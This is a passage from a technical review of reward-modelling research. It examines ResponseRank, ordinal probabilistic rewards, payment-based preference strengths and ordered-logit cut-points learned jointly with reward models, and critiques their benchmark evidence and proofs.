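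The rankings are sensitive to errors, however. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled half of the agreement scores, the longer rankings, which averaged 4.6 comparisons, did worse than the Bradley–Terry loss. Rankings of two were much more robust but gained less from clean scores.

### Control tasks

Training an agent on a learned reward tests more directly whether distances matter, because the agent has to trade some rewards against others. Kaufmann and colleagues ran this test on three simulated robots and a motorway-merging task. They calculated both the preferences and their strengths from the true rewards instead of collecting human judgements.

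Without added noise, ResponseRank's agents finished with higher average rewards on three of the four tasks. For the simulated swimmer, the average was 168 against 21, but with a standard deviation of 145 over only five runs. The result was most consistent on the merging task, where ResponseRank averaged 12.1 against 11.6 and stayed ahead at every noise level. For the simulated two-legged walker, ResponseRank finished behind at three of the four noise levels. Kaufmann and colleagues call these experiments small-scale, and most of the differences are within the margin of error.

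### A distribution for each response

ResponseRank still gives every response a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, which gives each response a probability distribution over nine quality scores. The researchers ask a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9 and read off the probabilities it assigns to the nine digits as its next word. They then treat the ratings of two responses as independent draws. If p_A(i) is the probability that response A gets score i, then

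P(A beats B) = Σ_i p_A(i) · [p_B(1) + … + p_B(i − 1)].

Training raises this probability for the response the rater preferred. An ordered logit models raters' answers on an ordinal scale, but here the raters make only binary choices and the ordinal scale is used for the model's output.

The two ratings correspond to Thurstone's varying impressions, but his are normally distributed, while each rating here can have any distribution over the nine scores, including a wide one or one with two peaks. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which the difference between the two scores is logistic with a fixed spread, as happens when both have Gumbel noise of the same width. The nine-score version can only approximate this case because Gumbel noise is unbounded.

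With the extra freedom, a response can be more likely to win a comparison yet have a lower average score. Suppose A gets a 6 with probability 60% and a 1 otherwise, while B always gets a 5. A beats B 60% of the time, but A's average score is only 4. The researchers use the average as the reward once training is over, so the reward can be higher for the response that is less likely to win under the model.

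The model can also represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, B to score 1, 6 or 8, and C to score 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. The cycle disappears when the developer reduces each distribution to its average, because all three averages are 5.

Comparisons don't identify the position of the distributions either. Moving both up by one point leaves P(A beats B) unchanged, as long as neither runs off the scale. A 7 means "good" because of how the language model already interprets the rating instructions, which describe 1–3 as bad, 4–6 as normal and 7–9 as good.

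To fix these positions, the researchers label individual responses as bad, normal or good and train the model to put its probability in the matching third of the scale. This rule alone would not move a good response from 7 to 9 when the other response is normal, because every score of 7 or more is already higher than every score from 4 to 6. The researchers therefore count more score combinations as correct, so that training keeps moving the two responses' scores apart. This method, which they call Region Flooding Tuning, can use labelled and unlabelled pairs together.

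### Where the gains of 2.9% to 7.4% come from

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that the method improves accuracy by 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. The paper doesn't explain the calculation, but the range matches the lead of its 32-billion-parameter model over the best and worst public models in its main table. That model averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, against 71.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 66.8 for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. These systems, all from 2024, differ from the new one in size, design and training data, so the gaps don't measure the effect of using distributions.

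A better comparison uses the same language model and changes only the loss. Replacing the new loss with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered results by 1.1% to 2.1%. The advantage also depended on the benchmark. On a benchmark of pairwise preferences, the new model scored 63.9, behind GPT-4o at 67.1 and a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model at 68.3.

Adding quality labels slightly lowered the average score, from 74.2 to 73.9. Scores rose on questions with a checkable answer and fell on the original RewardBench. GPT-4o supplied most of the labels, with human corrections for wrong answers in mathematics and programming. The researchers suspect that errors in the labels caused the mixed results.

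They found a steadier benefit with role-playing dialogues, which six human experts had labelled. The next table gives the average of four measures of how well each reward model identified good and bad responses. The weighted loss multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 3 or 10, depending on how far apart the two quality labels are.

| Loss | Role-play data only | Role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
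| Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley–Terry with weights | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Distributions, no quality labels | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Distributions with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Among the methods that used the labels, those based on distributions scored 1.2 and 2.3 points higher than those based on weights. Without the labels, the distribution-based methods did about as well as the weight-based methods that used them. The test has only 500 questions, though each has five to ten responses.

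The labels also made the model's confidence better calibrated. On RewardBench, the average gap between its confidence in a quality level and how often that level was correct fell from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. GPT-4o helped produce both the training labels and the labels for this test, which probably makes the result look better than it would with independent judges.

The researchers also argue that a wide or two-peaked distribution can represent disagreement among raters. The benchmarks use only the average score, so they don't test this claim.

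### Asking for the amount

Other researchers still ask people about strength, but in different ways. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2021 method in which people move a slider towards the better option, and a 2025 method called DistQ, which shows people two comparisons and asks which is easier to decide. A 2024 method has people sort items into levels such as good, acceptable and dangerous, then say how the gaps between levels compare.

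Whitfill and Slocum asked their five labelers a hypothetical payment question, but some labelers instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. One labeler assigned 6.34 to replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures, and 0.13 to a more formal explanation of the nuclear family.

If w is the stated amount, their reward model minimises the squared error

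(r_w − r_l − w)²,

where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Like a soft label, this gives the score difference a finite target. The researchers divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, so a person who names large sums for everything gets no extra influence. The same step removes any real difference in how much people care.

On a small set of shared pairs, the labelers agreed about 67% of the time. They received bonuses for agreeing, which may have encouraged them to guess what others would say.

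Whitfill and Slocum take the overall distribution of the amounts as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because it is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. That inference is mistaken because the model assumes logistic noise when people compare one particular pair, and does not restrict how utility differences vary from pair to pair.

Their first training experiment is the most informative, because it checks the amounts against a separate judgement. Labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts. They chose a response and named an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 cases, a version of DPO trained on the amounts favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the version trained on the amounts favoured the preferred model 91.7% of the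 time, and ordinary DPO 33.3%. The amounts therefore helped to predict how people would trade one prompt against another. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising.

A second experiment used simulated preferences whose exact strengths came from a reward model. Training on strengths gave 50% more reward than training on choices, and did better after 2,000 steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. This shows how valuable strengths would be if people could report them without error.

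With the real amounts, the improvement was smaller. Both methods favoured the preferred response on about 51% of held-out pairs. When the researchers weighted each pair by its stated amount, the version trained on amounts scored 56.7% and the other scored 52.8%. The version trained on amounts did better when responses differed in substance but worse when they differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%), which is expected if labelers pay little for style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4, it won 5.9% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the other method.

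These figures depend heavily on β, the weight of the drift penalty. The unweighted result was 65% for amounts and 50% for choices when β was 0.01 instead of 0.1, and 34% for both when β was 0.25. The experiments compare amounts only with binary choices, so they don't show whether amounts give a developer more information than graded answers such as "slightly better" or "much better".

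## 2026: Cut-points learned together with the reward model

Raters have to do extra work to name a payment or compare two comparisons, whereas existing datasets contain hundreds of thousands of ordinary grades. Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on those grades with the ordered logit. Training estimates the cut-points along with the scores, so nobody has to choose a margin, such as 3, or a probability, such as 95%, for "much better" in advance.

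### The loss for one grade

Let d be the first response's score minus the second's, and write F_j = σ(a_j − d) for the probability of grade j or lower. The loss for a pair with grade j is

−log (F_j − F_(j−1)),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the ordered logit gives to the observed grade. Each training step adjusts both the network's weights and the cut-points to reduce it.

The push on the difference is F_j + F_(j−1) − 1, the same slope that determined how much information a grade carries. It widens the first response's lead when positive and narrows it when negative. The table gives its value for the cut-points from the goldfish example.

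| Grade of the first response | d = −3 | d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Better | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0 | −0.89 |
| Slightly better | 0.96 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.96 |
| About the same | 0.89 | 0 | −0.74 | −0.98 |

The push is zero when d is in the middle of the grade's slot, at d = 1 for "slightly better" and d = 2 for "better". These grades therefore have finite targets, as they do with soft labels, but the ordered logit pushes back much harder when the lead is too large. At d = 5, the push is 0.96 for a "slightly better" label, compared with 0.24 for a soft label of 0.75. The top grade has no upper boundary, so its push shrinks as d grows but never reaches zero. The targets also move during training because the cut-points are learned. If many "slightly better" pairs have leads above the cut-point at 1.5, the loss both reduces those leads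 and raises the cut-point.

The datasets were HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose published grades don't quite fit the model. A published zero is an average of raters who took opposite sides, and Wang and colleagues left such pairs out of training. Afsharrad and colleagues appear to have kept them, since they report 8,677 training pairs and 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, compared with Wang and colleagues' 6,766 and 352. The ordered logit treats the extra pairs as ties, which is a reasonable approximation because raters are most likely to split over close pairs. The grades also average three raters who roughly agreed, so they are less noisy than a single rater's grades, and the learned scores would overstate how reliably a single rater picks the better response.

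### How much of this is new

Afsharrad and colleagues call their method the first principled framework for ordinal preferences in reward modelling, but the probability model is 40 years old. The abstract of Gerhard Tutz's *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) describes an ordered answer that expresses strength of preference, derives the model from random utilities, and includes ties as a special case. It also mentions conditions under which scale values exist and an account of how far they are unique. Agresti used the same formula, with the same symmetric cut-points, for the secretaries and their seven grades. Afsharrad and colleagues cite McCullagh's general model from 1980 but neither Tutz nor Agresti.

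Methods for computing utilities from an item's features also existed earlier. Cattelan reviewed them in 2012, along with methods for graded comparisons. In reward modelling, Liu and colleagues proposed a probability model for ordinal feedback in 2024, but it was based on population shares instead of cut-points.

The new part is using a large neural network. Agresti estimated four free utilities and three cut-points from 300 answers. Here a language model with seven or eight billion parameters computes the utility of any text, including responses no rater has seen, while gradient descent adjusts the cut-points. This raises practical problems that Agresti didn't have, such as keeping the cut-points in order and stopping the scores from growing without limit.

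### Keeping the cut-points in order

An ordinary gradient step could move one cut-point past another, which would give some grade a negative probability. Afsharrad and colleagues avoid this by learning the gaps between the cut-points as exponentials. In the symmetric version, the three cut-points above zero are

a₄ = e^(α₁), a₅ = a₄ + e^(α₂), a₆ = a₅ + e^(α₃),

and the three below zero are their mirror images. Values of −0.69, 0 and 0 for the αs give the cut-points 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Since an exponential is always positive, any values of the αs produce a valid order. The method becomes awkward when a gap should be close to zero, because its α must then fall towards minus infinity. This would happen if raters hardly used one of the grades.

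The researchers also describe letting the cut-points move freely and then correcting their order after each step. In another variant, they updated the cut-points only once every 10, 50 or 100 steps. They found the exponentials the most robust choice. Updating the cut-points less often generally didn't help once they had tuned the learning rates.

A second version learns all six cut-points separately. Afsharrad and colleagues motivate it by psychological asymmetries, such as raters criticising more readily than they praise. That reason doesn't apply here, because each of the six grades on the HelpSteer2 form names the better response, so a rater who thinks poorly of the second response can only say that the first is better. Free cut-points can, however, detect an effect of position. Wang and colleagues report that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%,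 and suggest that the second may more often have come from a stronger model or may have left a fresher impression. In an ordered logit that ignores the texts, this imbalance shifts the cut-points by about 0.1 or less. The two versions should therefore have learned nearly the same thing.

### A penalty for every cut-point on the wrong side

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested a loss from 2005 that Rennie and Srebro, in *Loss Functions for Preference Levels*, had developed for predicting film ratings. It treats each cut-point as a separate yes-or-no question: should the difference lie above it or below it? The all-threshold loss adds up the answers:

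Σ −log σ(±(a_l − d)),

where the sum runs over all the cut-points. The sign is plus if the observed grade places d below a_l and minus if it places d above.

For a film or a pair of responses, the prediction's error in grades equals the number of cut-points on the wrong side of the predicted score. The all-threshold loss divided by log 2 is an upper bound on this error. Rennie and Srebro contrast this loss with one that penalises only the two cut-points around the correct grade.

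The all-threshold loss differs most from the ordered-logit loss when the grade is far from the model's prediction. With d = 1 and the goldfish cut-points, a grade of "slightly better" gives an ordered-logit loss of 1.41 and an all-threshold loss of 1.46. For a grade of "much worse", the losses are 3.53 and 9.46, and the gradient with respect to d is four times as large under the all-threshold loss. A single badly wrong label therefore has more influence under the all-threshold loss.

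On MovieLens film ratings, Rennie and Srebro found that ordinary least squares had an average error of 1.33 grades, while every method designed for discrete grades had an average error below 0.8. The all-threshold loss had the lowest average error (p < 10⁻¹⁶). It also predicted the exact grade most often, but that lead could have been due to chance (p < 0.14). Rennie and Srebro also suggested learning separate cut-points for each user, because users apply the rating scale differently, whereas Afsharrad and colleagues use one set for all raters.

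Neither loss is better in theory. *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* (Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort, 2017) shows that minimising either the all-threshold loss or the ordered-logit loss gives the smallest possible average miss when the true probabilities are known and the predictor can take any form. The paper's main results assume that the cut-points can vary freely from one example to the next, which isn't possible in a reward model with shared cut-points.

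The all-threshold rule in the 2026 paper appears to contain a slip. Afsharrad and colleagues number the grades from −3 to 3 and the cut-points −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Their proof requires d to be above every cut-point numbered lower than the grade and below the rest. For a tie (grade 0), d must therefore lie between cut-points −1 and 1. The same is true for "slightly better" (grade 1), so the two grades would have identical losses for every pair. "Much better" (grade 3) would lie between cut-points 2 and 3, and no grade would lie above cut-point 3. The rule places the negative grades correctly.

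The code may well be right. The paper's plots number the cut-points from 0 to 5, and if the grades run from 0 to 6, the same rule gives seven separate slots, and the ordered-logit formula in the paper's appendix also includes all seven. But if the experiments used the rule as written, they tested a lopsided version of the all-threshold loss.

### Why the scores run away

Once a network has put every training pair in the correct category (separation), multiplying all the scores and cut-points by the same, ever larger number keeps reducing the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that both the ordered-logit loss and the all-threshold loss fall to zero as this multiplier grows.

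A single pair in the wrong slot stops the growth. If d is 0.2 short of its slot, multiplying everything by 100 leaves it 20 short and raises the loss on that pair to about 20. The best multiplier is then finite, though it can still be very large.

To control the scale, Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty of λ Σ a_l² to the loss. They show its effect with a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3. Without the penalty, the cut-points kept growing throughout training, the outer ones fastest, and the scores of chosen and rejected responses drifted apart on both training and evaluation pairs. With λ = 1, the cut-points settled within the first 100,000 steps. With λ = 0.1 they settled later, after several plateaus separated by sudden jumps. The inner cut-points stabilised before the outer ones in every case. (HelpSteer3 has about 40,000 pairs, so eight passes in batches of 64 would be only about 5,000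 updates. The steps probably count training examples.)

The runaway growth is consistent with the theorem but doesn't strictly test it. The symmetric model reached only about 85% exact accuracy on its HelpSteer3 training pairs, so it still put some pairs in the wrong slot. The best multiplier rises as a network fits more of its training pairs, and that alone could produce the same curves.

Afsharrad and colleagues also state that the penalty guarantees a finite optimum, but it doesn't if the network can set each response's score separately. The penalty holds the top cut-point in place, but the loss on a "much better" pair still falls as the preferred response's lead grows from 5 to 10 to 20. Their scores still levelled off, probably because the gradient is tiny at such leads and the learning rate declines during training.

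The penalty affects the spacing of the cut-points as well as the scale, because it pulls hardest on the outer ones, which have the largest squares. The learned width of "better" therefore depends partly on λ, so it can't be read as the raters' own usage in the way the width of the secretaries' "moderate" band could. The researchers also had to choose λ. They tried six values and found that the best one varied with the model and dataset.

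Anyone who repeats the experiment will need to know how the code applies λ. The formula adds the penalty once to the total loss over all pairs, but the published algorithm adds it to the loss of every batch. The squares of the goldfish cut-points add up to 17.5, while a model that guesses all seven grades with equal probability has an average loss of only 1.95 per pair. λ = 1 is therefore a very strong penalty if the batch loss is an average, but a mild one if it is a sum over 64 pairs.

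### Benchmark results

Afsharrad and colleagues started from three fine-tuned language models, Llama (eight billion parameters), Mistral and Zephyr (seven billion each). They trained each model separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 with six losses, three with learned cut-points and three with hand-set numbers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, on RewardBench for every row except the last. The last two rows average all six combinations of model and dataset, first on RewardBench and then on RM-Bench, which has subtler errors and misleading differences in style.

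| Model and data | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Ordered logit, symmetric | Ordered logit, free | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
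| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| RewardBench average | 75.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 78.5 | 75.1 | 75.3 |
| RM-Bench average | 62.8 | 62.0 | 59.9 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 60.7 |

The symmetric ordered logit has the best average on both benchmarks, leading the hand-set losses by 1.7 to 4.7 points on RewardBench and by 1.0 to 3.9 on RM-Bench. It comes first in seven of the twelve comparisons, three on RewardBench and four on RM-Bench. But a developer who tried all three hand-set losses and kept the best one for each model would have matched it to within 0.2 points on average.

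Learning the cut-points wasn't enough by itself to beat the weighted loss. The free ordered logit and the all-threshold loss also learn them, and on average both did worse than the weighted loss on both benchmarks. Because the all-threshold loss used free cut-points, the fair comparison is with the free ordered logit, which it beat in all six comparisons on HelpSteer2 and lost to in all six on HelpSteer3. Nobody has tested the all-threshold loss with symmetric cut-points.

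Afsharrad and colleagues take the symmetric version's lead over the free one as evidence that human preferences are symmetric, but symmetry seems unlikely to explain the lead. The free version has only three more parameters, in a model with billions, and the asymmetry in the data is slight. Yet the gap on RewardBench reaches 7.9 points for Zephyr on HelpSteer3. The symmetric version won ten of the twelve comparisons, so the free one may be harder to train.

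Chance could also explain many of the differences in the table, because the researchers trained each model with only one random seed. Comparing Mistral with Zephyr gives a rough idea of how much scores vary, since both are versions of the same seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with similar fine-tuning and should produce similar results. Their scores usually differ by one to three points, but the soft-label loss on HelpSteer2 scored 69.4 with one and 80.7 with the other. Soft labels beat the symmetric ordered logit by 3.9 points on Zephyr but lost by 8.5 on Mistral, and neither result is strong evidence about which loss is better.

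None of the methods helped much with technical questions. On RM-Bench's mathematics and programming pairs, nearly every score was between 48% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The tables also omit the plain Bradley–Terry loss, so they don't show how much grades helped compared with binary labels. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication by early December 2026.

### Predicting the grade itself

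A reward model with cut-points can predict both the preferred response and the grade of the preference. On HelpSteer3 validation pairs, the symmetric Llama model predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one grade about 85% of the time. The version trained on HelpSteer2 reached 29.7% and 72.5% on that dataset's test set. The HelpSteer3 model had over four times as many training pairs and made eight passes through the data, compared with five for the HelpSteer2 model. The grades are also distributed differently in the two datasets, so the exact-grade rates are not directly comparable. The HelpSteer2 model predicted the exact grade for 60.2% of its training pairs, about twice its rate on the test set.

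Afsharrad and colleagues then asked whether a developer could get the same result by fitting cut-points after training. They took models already trained with margins, weights and soft labels, left the scores unchanged, and fitted cut-points to the training data with the ordered-logit loss. For comparison, the first row of the next table shows the results for someone who answers "about the same" to every pair. Afsharrad and colleagues don't make this comparison, and its figures come from the distribution of grades that Wang and colleagues published.

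| Method | Exact grade | Within one | Within two | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "about the same" | 22% | about 55% | about 83% | about 1.4 |
| Weight, cut-points fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |
| Margin, cut-points fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Soft label, cut-points fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Symmetric ordered logit, trained jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |

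Joint training beats the constant answer by about 8 points in exact grades and 17 within one grade. The other three methods do worse than the constant answer on every measure. Reward models that usually pick the right winner must contain some information about the grade, so something probably went wrong when the researchers fitted the cut-points.

One likely cause is the noise, which they fixed at 1. During joint training, the network can adjust its scores to suit that noise, but a finished model's scores are fixed, and the fit had no scale parameter to multiply them by. Suppose a model's score differences were always 0 for ties, 1.10 for "slightly better", 1.73 for "better" and 2.94 for "much better". The last three values are the targets set by Apple's soft labels. Cut-points between these four values would recover every grade. But with the noise at 1 and HelpSteer2's mix of grades, the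 likelihood is highest with cut-points near 0.75, 2.0 and 3.6. Every "better" pair is then predicted as "slightly better", and every "much better" pair as "better", so 45% of the predictions are wrong. Multiplying the differences by a large enough number before fitting the cut-points would remove all the errors.

Scores can also be too large for the fixed noise, which is more likely with margins and weights. If the scale were free, the fit could shrink the scores. At a scale of zero, it would predict the overall share of each grade for every pair. The researchers also fitted the cut-points to the same pairs they had used to train the reward models. Networks tend to score memorised responses too far apart, so those cut-points may be in the wrong place for new pairs. The experiment shows that this repair fails, but not that joint training is necessary. A fairer test would add a scale parameter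 and fit it and the cut-points to a few hundred held-out pairs.

The prediction rule adds another uncertainty. Afsharrad and colleagues describe choosing the slot that contains d as equivalent to choosing the most probable grade, but the two rules can disagree when a slot is narrow. With the secretaries' cut-points, a difference of 0.6 lies in the slot for "mild", but the model gives "mild" a probability of 11% and "moderate" 30%.

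### The size of the errors

Afsharrad and colleagues compared two Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer2, one with the plain Bradley–Terry loss and one with the symmetric ordered logit. On RewardBench, the plain model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the ordinal model 282, or 35% fewer. In the wrongly ranked pairs, the worse response outscored the better one by an average of 3.83 under the plain model and 0.50 under the ordinal model, a reduction of 87%. The largest gap was about 20 for the plain model and about 2.5 for the ordinal model.

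The reduction from 433 to 282 errors is the best evidence in the paper that grades improve on binary labels, although it comes from one run of each method. The lower count is hard to reconcile with the main results. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so 282 errors is an error rate of 9.4%, but the ordinal model's average accuracy of 84.3% implies 15.7%. The average gives equal weight to four categories of different sizes, but the gap seems too large to come from weighting alone. The two analyses may have used different saved versions of the model.

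The 87% reduction in error size is less informative, because it depends on the scale of the scores. The penalty keeps the ordinal model's scores small, and the plain model had no similar constraint. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.50 and its largest to about 2.6 without changing any rankings. Relative to its average error, the plain model's largest error was no larger than the ordinal model's.

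Scale still matters to anyone who uses the scores without adjusting them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3.83 in favour of the wrong response means a 98% probability that it is better, while a gap of 0.50 means 62%. In reinforcement learning, scores that are 7.6 times too large also weaken the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A developer can correct both problems by dividing the scores by a single number estimated from held-out comparisons. Showing that ordinal training does more than this would require comparing the two models with their scores on the same scale.

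### Training on damaged labels

Afsharrad and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the HelpSteer2 labels. In one experiment they moved labels up or down by one grade at random, and in another they replaced them with one of the seven grades chosen at random. They then trained the symmetric Llama model on these labels and tested it on uncorrupted benchmarks.

| Share of labels damaged | Moved one grade, RewardBench | Moved one grade, RM-Bench | Random grade, RewardBench | Random grade, RM-Bench |
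|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 65.4 | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 66.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 65.5 | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 64.7 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

Moving every label by one grade did almost no harm. This makes sense because the benchmarks only test the direction of a preference, which a one-grade shift never reverses. For example, "slightly better" can become a tie or "better", but not "slightly worse".

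The researchers call this a systematic shift and say the learned cut-points absorb the bias. But each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the test adds random error and very little bias. A better test would use a rater who consistently exaggerates, turning every "slightly better" into "better" and every "better" into "much better". One set of cut-points could absorb that habit if all raters shared it, but if only some did, the model would need separate cut-points for each rater.

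Random grades do more damage because each has a three-in-seven chance of reversing the preference. When half the labels are random, about 21% of the pairs with a clear direction point the wrong way and 71% still point the right way, so the model can learn from the majority. Even with 75% random labels, 57% point the right way and 32% the wrong way. Any reasonable loss should tolerate such noise to some extent, and the researchers didn't put the plain, margin, weighted or soft-label losses through the same tests, so the results don't show that ordinal training is more robust than the alternatives.

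The noise tests also suggest how much results vary from run to run. The model's score on RewardBench's reasoning questions was 80.4 with clean labels, 72.6 with 75% of labels moved, and 88.1 with all of them moved. The extra noise is very unlikely to have caused the 15.5-point rise between the last two runs. The overall average changed by 3.8 points between the same two runs, as much as most of the gaps between losses in the main comparison.

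### Grades in direct preference optimization

The same loss works in principle for DPO. Afsharrad and colleagues replace each response's score with DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), and keep the rest of the formula. Training would then fit the cut-points and the language model together, without a separate reward model.

This would change how far DPO moves the language model. With ordinary DPO, a single "slightly better" label keeps widening the gap between two responses' implicit rewards, however large it becomes. With the goldfish cut-points, the widening would stop when the gap reaches 1. If β is 0.1, the language model has by then multiplied the odds between the two responses by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the starting model. For long texts, this factor is less extreme than it looks, because it is the product of small changes in the probabilities of hundreds of words. A tie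 would leave the odds as they were in the starting model, as in the versions of DPO with ties.

In the DPO version, "much better" pairs would still have no finite target. An excessive score from a reward model can do only limited harm until someone trains on it, but DPO computes the score from the language model's own probabilities, so runaway growth would directly move the model away from its starting point. Afsharrad and colleagues recommend the same penalty on the cut-points, which would not stop the growth for the top grade. They left all experiments with the DPO version to future work.
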